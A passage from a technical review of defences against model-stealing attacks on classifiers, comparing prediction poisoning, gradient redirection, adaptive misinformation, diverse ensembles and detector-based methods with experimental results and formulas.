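| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 12.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| CUB200, related | 40.3 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
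| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

When the target loses one point of accuracy, MAD beats random in all six cases, by between 1.1 and 4.5 points. At the fixed L1 distance, its lead is below 1.5 points in every case except CIFAR-100 with related queries. The comparison also depends on how much accuracy the defender will give up. When the target loses five points, MAD does far better than random on CIFAR-10 with unrelated queries (25.9% against 14.0%), but worse on CUB200 with unrelated queries (62.1% against 65.1%). Gradient information therefore seems to help, but on some targets a randomly chosen wrong class does nearly as well or better.

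The choice of stand-in may be part of the reason. Orekondy and colleagues compared an untrained stand-in with ones trained to about 25%, 50% and 75% test accuracy, and the untrained one protected best. They suggest that a network with a high loss provides a stronger gradient signal. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that perturbations designed on untrained stand-ins carried over very poorly to real copies. Stand-ins did best when they had learned from the target's answers to the attacker's own queries, and stopping their training after 10 of 50 epochs gave the strongest defence in most cases. They think the earlier result may have arisen because the trained stand-ins had learned from the defender's data, which the attacker never sees.

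This evidence comes from their method, not from MAD, but the problem should apply to any defence that estimates G. Their remedy is also hard to apply. They assume in their experiments that the attacker sends all its queries in one batch before training starts, so the stand-in can learn from the complete set. A real service receives queries one at a time, mixed with those of honest customers, and would have to keep retraining its stand-in.

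Mazeika and colleagues also point out that MAD handles every answer separately. The shifts it adds to the copy's weights for different images may point in opposite directions and can partly cancel over a whole training set. Tests of their own method support this, since pushing every answer in one shared direction did more damage than pushing each one away from its own true gradient.

### Countermeasures that failed

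An attacker who suspects MAD could change how they train the copy. Orekondy and colleagues tried several such changes on CIFAR-10, and none got around the defence.

The defender used a VGG-16 network as a stand-in for the attacker's copy, but the defence also worked against attackers who used ResNet-34, DenseNet and AlexNet. This was uncertain beforehand because G depends on the network, so a copy with a different architecture might have responded differently to the altered probabilities.

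The optimisers Adam and Adagrad rescale the step for each weight using past gradients, so the copy's weights do not move exactly along the gradient whose direction MAD is designed to change. Training the copy with them did not restore its accuracy either.

**Repeated queries.** If a defence adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can send the same image many times and average the noise away. This doesn't work against MAD, which always gives the same image the same altered answer because its stand-in has fixed weights. Orekondy and colleagues let the attacker send randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each image, which can get different answers, but this did not defeat the defence.

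The attacker did best by discarding the probabilities and training on the top labels. This almost completely defeated MAD-argmax, but the copy was still 9 points worse under plain MAD.

### One backward pass per class

MAD is slow because the solver needs G, which has a row for every class. Computing each row takes a backward pass, which works back from the stand-in's output to find how each weight affects the log-probability of that class. A classifier with 256 classes therefore needs 256 backward passes to answer a single query. Orekondy and colleagues measured the time per answer on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

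| Target | Classes | Without defence | With MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.9 ms | 6.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.9 ms | 8.6 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 ms | 69 ms |
| CUB200 | 200 | 4.5 ms | 447 ms |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 4.9 ms | 816 ms |

On both CIFAR datasets, MAD adds about 0.67 milliseconds per class. On Caltech256 it makes each answer about 165 times slower, although using a smaller stand-in model, ResNet-34, reduced the time from 816 to about 300 milliseconds. Mazeika and colleagues measured longer times on an Nvidia A40: 0.15 seconds per query for CIFAR-10, 1.21 for CIFAR-100 and 2.66 for CUB200. A customer might accept a one-second delay for a single answer, but the provider must pay for the extra computing on every query, including those from honest customers. The method is too slow for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next words. Even at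 0.67 milliseconds per class, 50,000 classes would take more than half a minute.

A more recent defence avoids this cost by asking a simpler question about each class. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) developed the idea for language models, and Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to classifiers in 2026. The defender first measures how much a stand-in disagrees with the target on a set of held-out images, and computes the direction g in which changing the stand-in's weights would increase that disagreement fastest. Each class k then gets the score

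sₖ = (row k of G)·g.

A positive score means that teaching the copy to expect class k on this input should make it worse in general. The defender can closely estimate all K scores without the rows themselves. It stores two versions of the stand-in, one with its weights moved slightly along g and one with them moved the opposite way, and compares their log-probabilities for the query. This takes two forward passes, however many classes there are.

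The service adds λsₖ to the log-probability of each class k, where λ sets the strength, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Used alone on CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.5, this changed 26.1% of the top labels and lowered the target's accuracy by 12.2 points, but the copy's by only 5.9. The scores don't depend on how close two classes' probabilities are, so adding them easily changes the top label when the target's confidence is low.

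Ullah and Khojasteh therefore limit λ separately for each input. If class j has a higher score than the top class t, their probabilities become equal when λ = (log yₜ − log yⱼ) / (sⱼ − sₜ). The service keeps λ just below the smallest of these values, so the top label never changes.

With this limit, the copy's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The target lost no accuracy. The attacker in these tests had a strong advantage because it had the target's own training images, though without their labels. The defender also had an advantage because its stand-in had the same architecture as the copy, which a real defender could not count on. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test MAD, so their results don't show which method protects better. Like MAD-argmax, their method does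 nothing against an attacker who trains only on the labels the target returns.

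## Can the defender choose where the copy's training goes?

MAD turns each training step away from the true gradient but does not let the defender choose the new direction. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues introduced gradient redirection, which lets the defender pick a target direction z in the copy's parameter space. The method finds the altered probability vector that pushes the copy hardest in that direction within the perturbation budget.

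In principle, z can represent any behaviour that the defender can measure. Suppose φ is a number that depends on the copy's weights, such as its error on some test images or the probability it gives to one class for one image. A small training step changes φ in proportion to the inner product of the step and ∇φ, so a defender who wants φ to rise sets z = ∇φ.

### A greedy rule that is exact

Training on a returned vector ỹ moves the copy along Gᵀỹ. The defender therefore wants to

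maximize (Gᵀỹ)·z

over all vectors ỹ that have nonnegative entries, sum to 1 and lie within an L1 distance of ε from the true vector y. Nothing requires the top label to stay the same, so this is an accuracy-trading defence.

MAD's objective is hard to optimize because a cosine divides by the length of the update, which itself depends on ỹ. Without that division, the objective is a weighted sum of the returned probabilities:

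(Gᵀỹ)·z = Σₖ ỹₖcₖ, where cₖ = (row k of G)·z.

The number cₖ is the value of class k. It measures how strongly a unit of probability on that class pushes the copy along z. The constraints are linear too, once each change is split into an increase and a decrease, so this is a linear program. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of classes the constraint matrix for a single query could take up more than 10 gigabytes. They use a much simpler rule:

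1. Sort the classes by value.
2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the most valuable class, or less if that would take it above 1.
3. Take the same amount from the least valuable class. If that class runs out, take the rest from the next least valuable one, and so on.

Sorting is the slowest step, so the rule takes O(K log K) time for K classes.

No other vector does better. Let A be the total probability that an answer adds to some classes. The answer must remove the same total from others, so its L1 distance from y is 2A, and A can be at most ε/2. Adding A gains at most A times the highest value. Removing A loses at least as much value as taking it from the lowest-valued classes in order, since no class can lose more probability than it has. The greedy rule reaches both limits at once. Using the whole budget is also best, because any probability moved goes to a class worth at least as much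 as the one it left.

Mazeika and colleagues prove this by induction. They first show that an optimal answer raises the probability of the most valuable class as far as the constraints allow and takes as much as possible from the least valuable class. If the least valuable class's probability reaches zero before the budget runs out, they remove that class, which leaves a smaller problem of the same form.

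Even with an exact solution, the defender can usually only push the copy's training partly towards z, whichever z they choose. Every update is a weighted average of the K rows of G, so with ten classes the defender can only mix ten directions in a space that may have millions of dimensions. If enough probability can be taken from the least valuable class, the entire change to the update is ε/2 times the difference between two rows.

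### The three-class example again

In the example used for MAD, the one-layer stand-in outputs p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the true answer is y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the budget is ε = 0.5. The defender can work against the copy's training by setting z opposite to the true gradient, which makes the class values proportional to p − y = (−0.367, 0.133, 0.233). Class 1 has the lowest value and class 3 the highest, so the rule moves 0.25 from class 1 to class 3 and returns (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). This turns the gradient by about 45 degrees, two degrees more than MAD did.

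| Returned vector | How it was chosen | Angle to the true gradient | Progress on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.14, 0.35) | MAD | 43° | 41% |
| (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) | gradient redirection | 45° | 27% |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | largest possible angle | 51° | 40% |

The last column shows how much one small step reduces the copy's loss on the true answer, as a share of the reduction without a defence. It assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, where a longer gradient produces a longer step. Gradient redirection does best on this measure, even though another vector has a larger angle, because the inner product depends on the update's length as well as its direction. An optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, might reduce this advantage.

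The top label changes once the budget passes 0.6, and the step stops making progress at about 0.69. For MAD, these budgets were 0.675 and 0.85. Gradient redirection therefore stops the training at a smaller budget, but on this input it still has to change the customer's label first. At a budget of 1.6, the rule would need to move 0.8 of probability. Class 1 has only 0.7, so the rule would take all of that and another 0.1 from class 2, and return (0, 0.1, 0.9).

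### Computing the values without one pass per class

Unlike MAD, gradient redirection does not need the rows of G themselves. It needs only the K values in the vector Gz, and Mazeika and colleagues get them all together by double backpropagation:

1. Run the stand-in on the query, measure its cross-entropy loss against a probability vector ỹ, and take one backward pass. The negative of the resulting gradient is Gᵀỹ.
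2. Take the inner product with z. The result is a single number, Σₖ ỹₖcₖ.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to ỹ by backpropagating through the first backward pass. Since the number is linear in ỹ, its derivative with respect to ỹₖ is exactly cₖ.

They estimate that the extra computation equals about three forward passes, one for the first backward pass and two for the second, regardless of the number of classes.

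Each query took 0.04 seconds for CIFAR-10, 0.28 for CIFAR-100 and 0.42 for CUB200, roughly four to six times faster than MAD on the same hardware. This saving is useful, but for 200 classes it is much smaller than the number of passes would suggest. The time also rose sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, although both experiments used the same type of network and the number of passes should not have changed. Other parts of the implementation presumably took up much of the time.

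The two forward passes that Ullah and Khojasteh use for their scores would give a close estimate of the same values. *Antidistillation Sampling* notes that a Jacobian-vector product, which carries a derivative forward through the network, would give them exactly, but that software frameworks do not support it for some common operations.

The two methods use the values differently. Ullah and Khojasteh multiply each probability by a factor, which does little when the target gives one class nearly all the probability, because the others have almost none to multiply. With a strength of λ = 0.2, their perturbation lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.1 points. When they first softened the target's answers to give the other classes more probability, the copy's accuracy fell by 17.8 points, but the target's fell by 25.1. Gradient redirection can change such answers without this softening,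 because it can add ε/2 to a class whose probability was close to zero.

### One direction for every query

Mazeika and colleagues built a full defence, GRAD², on this algorithm. Its target direction in parameter space is the all-ones vector, so every answer pushes all of the copy's weights upwards. Using the same direction for every answer is meant to keep the pushes from cancelling out, as they can in MAD.

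With this choice, the value of a class is the sum of the entries in its row of G. It measures how much the stand-in's log-probability for that class would rise if every weight increased by the same small amount. The final layer contributes nothing to this sum, because raising all of its weights equally adds the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the one-layer example, all three values would be zero, so the rule would not favor any class. In a deep network, the differences between classes come entirely from the earlier layers.

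The all-ones direction is the same for every query, so the defender can process many queries together and get the same answers as when handling them separately. It also exists in a network of any architecture, while a direction computed from the stand-in's weights may have no counterpart in the copy. But Mazeika and colleagues describe it only as unhelpful to the attacker, and there is no obvious reason why moving the weights this way should be especially damaging.

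In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in which a shared direction had worked better than pushing away from the true gradient, and got a different result. They compared the versions on three target datasets, with related and unrelated queries, at settings that lowered the target's accuracy by one, two or five points. Pushing away from the true gradient left the copy less accurate in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The shared all-ones direction did better in four of the six comparisons at a one-point loss, but in none at a five-point loss.

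Most of these differences were below two points, and the accuracy of undefended copies varied by up to about a point between runs, so the comparison doesn't establish that either direction is better. But it makes the benefit of coordination look much smaller than it did in 2022. Wu and colleagues used different networks and trained them for twice as long, which may explain some of the disagreement.

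### Which stand-ins resemble the copy

The choice of stand-in matters because a perturbation that steers the stand-in may have no effect on the copy. To measure the effect on the copy, Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the copy's gradient and the all-ones direction for the altered answer, subtracted the same cosine for the true answer, and averaged the difference over the query set. A positive average means the perturbation pushed the copy the intended way, although the defender had designed it for the stand-in.

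They trained stand-ins on either the attacker's queries or the target's own training data, and stopped them after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs (passes through the data). They also trained three independent copies for 50 epochs, saving each one after every epoch, to see when in the copy's training each stand-in worked.

Because of these results, they gave GRAD² a stand-in trained on the attacker's queries for 10 epochs, instead of an untrained one like MAD's. They also found that stand-ins stopped early had more influence on the copy early in its training, while those trained for longer had more influence later.

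The briefly trained stand-ins usually protected best, so Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the early influence matters more. This is plausible because the copies' learning rate started high and shrank over time, so their largest steps came first.

The stand-in and the copy had the same architecture in these tests. Mazeika and colleagues also tested perturbations designed on a Wide ResNet against an attacker who trained a VGG-16 network, and the defence worked almost as well.

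However, all the direct measurements concern the all-ones direction, which is the same in every network, so they do not show that a defender could steer an unknown copy towards something more specific.

### Does the defender have the attacker's queries?

To train the stand-in model that GRAD² uses, the defender has to know which queries belong to the attacker. But in the same paper's threat model, Mazeika and colleagues say the defender may not even know an attack is under way. Their experiments avoid this problem only because all the queries arrive in one batch.

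When a live service answers an attacker's first queries, its stand-in has not yet been trained on any of that attacker's queries, and the service cannot improve those answers later. The defender could start with a stand-in trained on its own data, but such stand-ins transferred less well. Updating the stand-in during the attack is possible but takes a lot of computation. The largest query set in the experiments had 183,763 images, and the stand-in was trained on it for ten passes.

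Identifying an attacker's queries is also difficult. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Caliber* that a provider cannot reliably separate theft from heavy legitimate use, because the two overlap in both the number and the kind of queries. Attackers can also spread their queries across many accounts. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, of coordinated copying campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million interactions.

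The defender could instead train the stand-in on all incoming traffic. This might work reasonably well against an attacker whose images resemble honest customers' images. An attacker who sends unrelated images would be harder to anticipate, because those images might be only a small part of the traffic. Mazeika and colleagues did not test mixed traffic, so their results probably show what GRAD² can do under favourable conditions.

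### Planting a secret answer

A defender who can choose the direction of the copy's training could watermark the copy instead of ruining it. The watermark would be an unusual answer to a secret image. If a suspected copy gave that answer, the defender would have evidence of theft.

An earlier kind of watermark returns wrong answers to a few of the attacker's queries and later checks whether the suspected copy repeats them. Its weakness is that the attacker has those images and knows that any of them might be a test. With gradient redirection, the secret image never has to appear among the queries. The defender picks an image x_w and an answer y_w, and sets

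z = −∇H(y_w, F(x_w; w)),

where H is the cross-entropy loss and F is the copy. This is the direction in which the copy would move if it trained on the secret pair. The service then alters its answers to ordinary queries so that training on them also moves the copy this way.

Mazeika and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with attackers who sent unrelated images. They took the secret image from the target's test set, planted one image per copy, and averaged the results over three random choices of image and answer. The copies gave the planted answer an abnormally high probability on the secret image, compared with what they gave the same class on other test images.

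In the watermark experiment, Mazeika and colleagues computed z from the copy's actual weights and updated it after every training step. A real defender cannot see those weights, and cannot adjust the answers during training if the attacker collects them all beforehand. Mazeika and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that good stand-ins make such reprogramming possible without access to the copy, but the experiment does not test this. It shows that altered probabilities can carry a hidden instruction when the defender knows the copy's weights throughout training.

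### From class probabilities to text

Gradient-based perturbation has also been tried on models that produce text. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) generated 100 alternative translations of each sentence. It then returned the one that most changed the direction of a stand-in's gradient, choosing only from those close enough to the original translation. *Antidistillation Sampling* later used scores like cₖ to influence which words a language model produces.

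The effects have been modest. In one setting, Wallace and colleagues lowered the copy's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 34.5 to 32.7, while the target's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling against three attacks with 1,000 queries each. The copy's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.8% under one attack, fell from 63.3% to 59.8% under another, and rose slightly under the third.

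Marking a copy without seeing its weights has worked better with language models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key and the preceding words to select half the vocabulary as "green" at each position in a text. The defender uses a stand-in model to estimate which next words would most increase a copy's tendency to choose green words if the copy trained on them, and the target favours those words. To test a suspected copy, the owner checks whether it prefers green words more than chance would explain.

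This requires much less of the copy than giving a chosen answer to one secret image, because the owner can add up a faint preference over thousands of positions. In an example on school mathematics problems, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older watermark that favoured all green words equally and reduced the target's accuracy by the same amount. A lower p-value means chance is a less likely explanation. Xu and colleagues also found the new method more effective than the older one when the copy and the stand-in came from different model families.

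## What if only suspicious queries get wrong answers?

Reverse sigmoid, prediction poisoning and gradient redirection alter every answer, so the defender has to keep the changes small enough for honest customers to tolerate. Adaptive misinformation returns the true probabilities for inputs that resemble the target's training data and replaces them completely with wrong ones for all other inputs.

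*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) starts from the observation that attackers' queries are mostly out-of-distribution, and that classifiers tend to be less confident about such inputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the top probability was high for most ordinary test images but mostly lower for queries from the Knockoff Nets and JBDA attacks.

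### A detector, a second network and a switch

The detector compares the highest probability in the target's answer, y_max, with a threshold τ. If y_max is above τ, the service treats the input as legitimate. Otherwise, it flags the input as suspicious.

**Outlier exposure** makes the detector more reliable. Classifiers are sometimes confident about images unlike anything they have seen, so the defender trains the target on a second collection of unrelated images, the outliers, as well as its normal data. The training loss becomes

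(average of H(c, f(x)) over training images) + λ · (average of H(u, f(x′)) over outliers),

where f is the target, H is the cross-entropy loss, c is the correct label and u is the uniform vector. The second term teaches the target to be unsure about outliers, and λ sets how much that counts. A company that already has a finished classifier would have to retrain it.

**The misinformation network** supplies the wrong answers. The defender trains it on the target's normal data, but with the reverse cross-entropy loss

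−log(1 − m_c),

where m_c is the probability it gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when m_c is zero and grows without limit as m_c approaches 1. It does not specify which wrong class the network should prefer.

**The switch** combines the target's answer y with the misinformation network's answer m:

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αm, where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

Kariyappa and Qureshi set the slope ν to 1000 in all their experiments. Here are two inputs to a three-class target with τ = 0.8.

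| | Confident input | Unconfident input |
|---|---|---|
| Target's answer y | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Misinformation m | (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) | (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) |
| ν(y_max − τ) | 150 | −100 |
| α | about 10^(−65) | 1, to 43 decimal places |
| Returned vector ỹ | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) |
| L1 distance from y | 0 | 1.30 |

With such a steep slope, α falls from 0.99 to 0.01 while y_max rises by only 0.009, so nearly every answer comes entirely from one network or the other.

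The unconfident input loses its true top label, class 1, and comes back as class 3. Adaptive misinformation is therefore an accuracy-trading defence. It has no perturbation budget, and the defender controls the trade through τ. Raising τ flags more inputs, which catches more of the attacker's queries and also more honest ones. (The paper has this backwards in one sentence, which recommends lowering τ to catch more, but its formula is clear.)

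The method is fast because it runs only one extra network. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* measured 0.14 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.10 for the undefended target model.

### Four image classifiers

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four targets. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent 50,000 queries and used the same architecture as the target.

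| Target | Accuracy before adding the defence | Outliers used in training | Images sent by Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | handwritten Japanese characters | handwritten letters |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5% | handwritten Japanese characters | handwritten characters |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Flowers-17 (17 kinds of flower) | 98.2% | photographs of rooms | ImageNet |

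The defender's outliers were always different images from the attacker's, but in the first three rows they were fairly similar. A defender who guessed the attacker's images less accurately might get a weaker detector.

Kariyappa and Qureshi varied τ to measure how the copy's accuracy fell as the target's accuracy fell. Against Knockoff Nets, adaptive misinformation beat prediction poisoning on all four datasets. The gap was largest on Flowers-17, where both defences lowered the target's accuracy by about seven points, to about 91%. The copy reached 63.6% under prediction poisoning and 14.3% under adaptive misinformation, compared with about 6% for guessing. The paper also reports reductions of up to 40% in the copy's accuracy when the target lost less than half a point.

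The advantage was smaller against JBDA. Adaptive misinformation did about as well as prediction poisoning, or slightly better, when the attacker trained on either labels or probabilities, whichever worked better.

In these tests, prediction poisoning with a large enough budget reduced the target's accuracy on honest inputs to zero, yet the copy still reached nearly 50% on MNIST and Flowers-17. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that a copy can learn from the mixed answers because they still correlate with the truth. The misinformation network's answers, by contrast, do not contain the true vector.

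They support this with the Hellinger distance, which for two probability vectors p and q is

√(1 − Σₖ √(pₖqₖ)).

This distance is 0 when the vectors are equal and 1 when they have no class in common. On MNIST, with the target at 92% accuracy under either defence, answers to the attacker were generally farther from the truth under adaptive misinformation than under prediction poisoning. For the unconfident input above, adaptive misinformation returned a vector 0.57 from the true one, while the vector that prediction poisoning gave for the same answer, (0.51, 0.14, 0.35), is 0.22 away.

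The distance between the returned vectors and the true ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because outputs can be far from the truth and still be correlated with it. If a service always swapped the names of two classes, its vectors would be far from the truth, but an attacker could still learn everything from them. With only two classes, an attacker can get the right answer from a reliably wrong network by picking the other class. The low accuracy of the copies is better evidence that the misinformation was hard to learn from.

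### When the detector is wrong

The defence depends on attackers sending more unusual inputs than honest customers do. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that existing attacks "invariably" use out-of-distribution queries, but Lee and colleagues had already tested reverse sigmoid in 2018 against an attacker whose images resembled the training data. The target model would classify most of that attacker's images confidently, so the service would return its unaltered predictions.

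An attacker without suitable data can still search for inputs that the detector accepts. Some attacks train a network to generate images that the target classifies with high confidence, and the detector uses high confidence as evidence that a query is legitimate.

*D-ADD* measured how well the highest probability separates honest queries from the attacker's. It set the threshold so that 95% of honest queries passed and counted how many of the attacker's queries also passed. In the first test, the honest queries came from the target's own test set. In the second, they were images of the same kinds of things from another dataset, with USPS digits for the MNIST target and STL-10 photographs for the CIFAR-10 target.

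| Target | Attacker's images | Attacker's queries that passed, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 5.3% | 56.8% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 90.6% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | not tested |
| Flowers-17 | photographs of rooms | 51.2% | not tested |

The second test matters more for a real service. Its customers used an MNIST classifier to read digits, as intended, but their digits came from different scans. To accept 95% of the customers' queries, the defender had to accept more than half of the attacker's pictures of clothing. These target classifiers were apparently trained without outlier exposure, so the detector in adaptive misinformation should do somewhat better.

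Average accuracy understates what flagged customers lose. The target's measured accuracy falls only a little, because many of the answers the service replaces were doubtful and some were already wrong. But flagged customers also don't see the target's real confidence. For the unconfident input above, the customer gets 0.70 for the wrong class, which looks as confident as the target's real answer.

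### Keeping only the confident answers

An attacker who knows about the defence can use the confidence of each answer to guess which network produced it. The defence returns the target network's own answer only when that network's top probability is high, so the attacker can discard every answer with a low top probability and train on the rest.

Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that this would improve the copy. They argue that the attacker would still need many more queries, since most would get wrong answers, and that the service could ban customers who send too many strange inputs. The number of queries depends on the detector. At the pass rates in the first test above, an attacker would need about 19 queries per true answer on MNIST, but only about three on CIFAR-10. At $0.50 per thousand queries, collecting 50,000 true answers from the CIFAR-10 target would cost about $73 instead of $25.

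To fix this, they propose making the two networks look equally confident, either by smoothing the target's probabilities or by sharpening the misinformation network's. They did not report testing this. Smoothing would also hide the target's real confidence from everyone, including honest customers, and sharpening would give a highly confident wrong answer to any honest customer whose input is flagged by mistake.

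### Five models that disagree about strange inputs

Two years later, *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) removed the detector. Its service uses one of five classifiers to answer each query and doesn't alter the probabilities. The classifiers give similar answers on normal inputs but different ones on strange inputs, so an attacker who sends strange inputs collects conflicting answers from the five models.

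Training has two aims. On the normal data, each model learns the correct labels. On a set of outliers, the defender minimizes

log Σ exp(cos(yᵃ, yᵇ)),

where the sum covers every pair of models a and b, and the cosine measures how closely their probability vectors align. The most similar pairs contribute most, so training mainly pushes those apart.

A sixth, much smaller network chooses which of the five models answers. The defender trains it on a secret, unrelated task, such as reading house numbers, and its output on the customer's image determines the choice. The choice looks arbitrary to the attacker, but it usually stays the same when the image changes slightly, as with a small rotation. Otherwise an attacker could send several versions of each image, collect answers from all five models and average them.

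The table gives the copy's accuracy under Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The ordinary ensemble has five models trained without the second aim. In the averaging attack, the attacker sent five heavily altered versions of each image, which took five times as many queries.

| Target | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | Ordinary ensemble | Diverse ensemble | Diverse ensemble, averaging attack |
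|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 83.5% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 27.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 84.3% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 27.2% | 54.8% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

The diverse ensemble beat adaptive misinformation on every dataset except Flowers-17. Both defenses lowered the target's accuracy by a similar amount, less than half a point. Adaptive misinformation looks much weaker in this comparison than in its own paper. It lowered the copy's accuracy by only two points on CIFAR-100 and seven on MNIST, though it still worked well on Flowers-17.

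On CIFAR-100 and Flowers-17, averaging brought the copies back to about the level seen with the ordinary ensemble, cancelling most of the protection that the disagreement had added. Averaging did not help the attacker on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST.

The ensemble still depends on strange queries, even though it never tests for them. Against JBDA, which starts from real training images and alters them slightly, it lowered the copy's accuracy by nine points on MNIST and by one point or less on the other four datasets. It also takes five times as much training, but each query needs only one of the five models and the small selector.

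### A cheaper version with one model

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the threshold but drops the misinformation network. It argues that adaptive misinformation harms honest customers whenever the detector is wrong. Its method, Deception, instead adds reverse-sigmoid noise to the answers to suspicious queries, which usually leaves the top label unchanged. A query took about 0.1 milliseconds, no longer than without a defence.

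The paper is unclear about which answers get noise. The text says that confident answers should get very little, because they are probably correct, but the printed formula adds noise when the top probability is *above* the threshold. The formula also uses one number for both the threshold and the strength of the noise, and the experiments raise that number to 1.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, the printed formula would add no noise at settings above 1.

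The paper tested Deception against Knockoff Nets and two attacks that generate their own images, MAZE and DFME. It also compared Deception with other defences against Knockoff Nets, allowing the target to lose one point of accuracy and its answers to move by an L1 distance of up to 0.9. On CIFAR-100, Deception raised the copy's error from 56.9% to 70.3%, while adaptive misinformation raised it to 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, Deception raised the error only from 18.0% to 21.9%. Adaptive misinformation did better on the bird dataset, where the copy's error was 88.9%, compared with 85.6% under Deception.

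### Looking for generated images

Two defences from 2025 replace the confidence threshold with a more elaborate detector. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks for signs that a computer generated the query image. It targets data-free attacks, in which a network generates all of the attacker's queries. Image generators leave faint traces when they enlarge small patterns into full pictures.

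For each query, the service feeds the image to an existing network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. It then computes the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. This gradient removes most of the picture's content but keeps the traces left by image generators. The service runs three classifiers on the gradient, each trained on fakes from a different kind of generator, and flags the image if any of them classifies it as fake. On single images, this caught 94.9% of the attackers' queries and wrongly flagged 4.1% of real ones.

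The service mildly perturbs the answer to a flagged query by adding 0.5 to every probability and rescaling the vector to sum to 1, so the order of the classes never changes. With ten classes, a completely certain answer comes back as 0.25 for the top class and 0.083 for each of the others. An attacker who works out the constant can easily undo this by multiplying each probability by 6 and subtracting 0.5. But once a customer has sent 50,000 queries, the service also cuts them off if more than half were flagged.

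Yang and colleagues tested the defence against seven data-free attacks. On CIFAR-10, copies of the undefended target reached 35% to 94% accuracy, while copies of the defended target reached 11% to 15%. Against the same attacks, adaptive misinformation lowered the copies' accuracy by only three to seven points. The target's own accuracy did not change.

Most of this protection comes from the cut-off, since 50,000 queries is 0.25% of the 20 million the attackers had planned to send. With the cut-off but no perturbation, the copy made by DFME reached 15.2%, compared with 11.8% with the full defence. With the perturbation on every answer but no detector or cut-off, it reached 53.5%.

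An attack that needs only 50,000 queries, such as Knockoff Nets, would finish before the cut-off. Its queries are also natural photographs, which should not look generated. Yang and colleagues did not test Knockoff Nets, and suggest using another detector for such attacks. A data-free attacker could also stay under the 50% limit by adding slightly more real photographs than generated images, or spread the queries over several accounts, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. And honest customers may have good reasons to send generated images.

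### Judging the account instead of the image

Some honest images look stranger than some of an attacker's images, so a detector that sees one query at a time will make mistakes. *D-ADD* judges each query together with the others that recently came from the same account. The service keeps a window of the last 16 or 32 queries and stores each one's features, which are the numbers the target computes just before its final layer. It groups them by predicted class and compares each group with the training images of that class, using

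d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^(1/2)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features, and μ′ and Σ′ are those of the account's queries. The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. The service averages d over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each, and returns a random label if the average is above a threshold.

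Comparing class by class protects a customer who sends only a few kinds of image, since classes missing from their queries don't count. Before the comparison, the service also moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the target model gives high probability. Honest customers' images from an unfamiliar source move close to the right centre, while most strange images hardly move.

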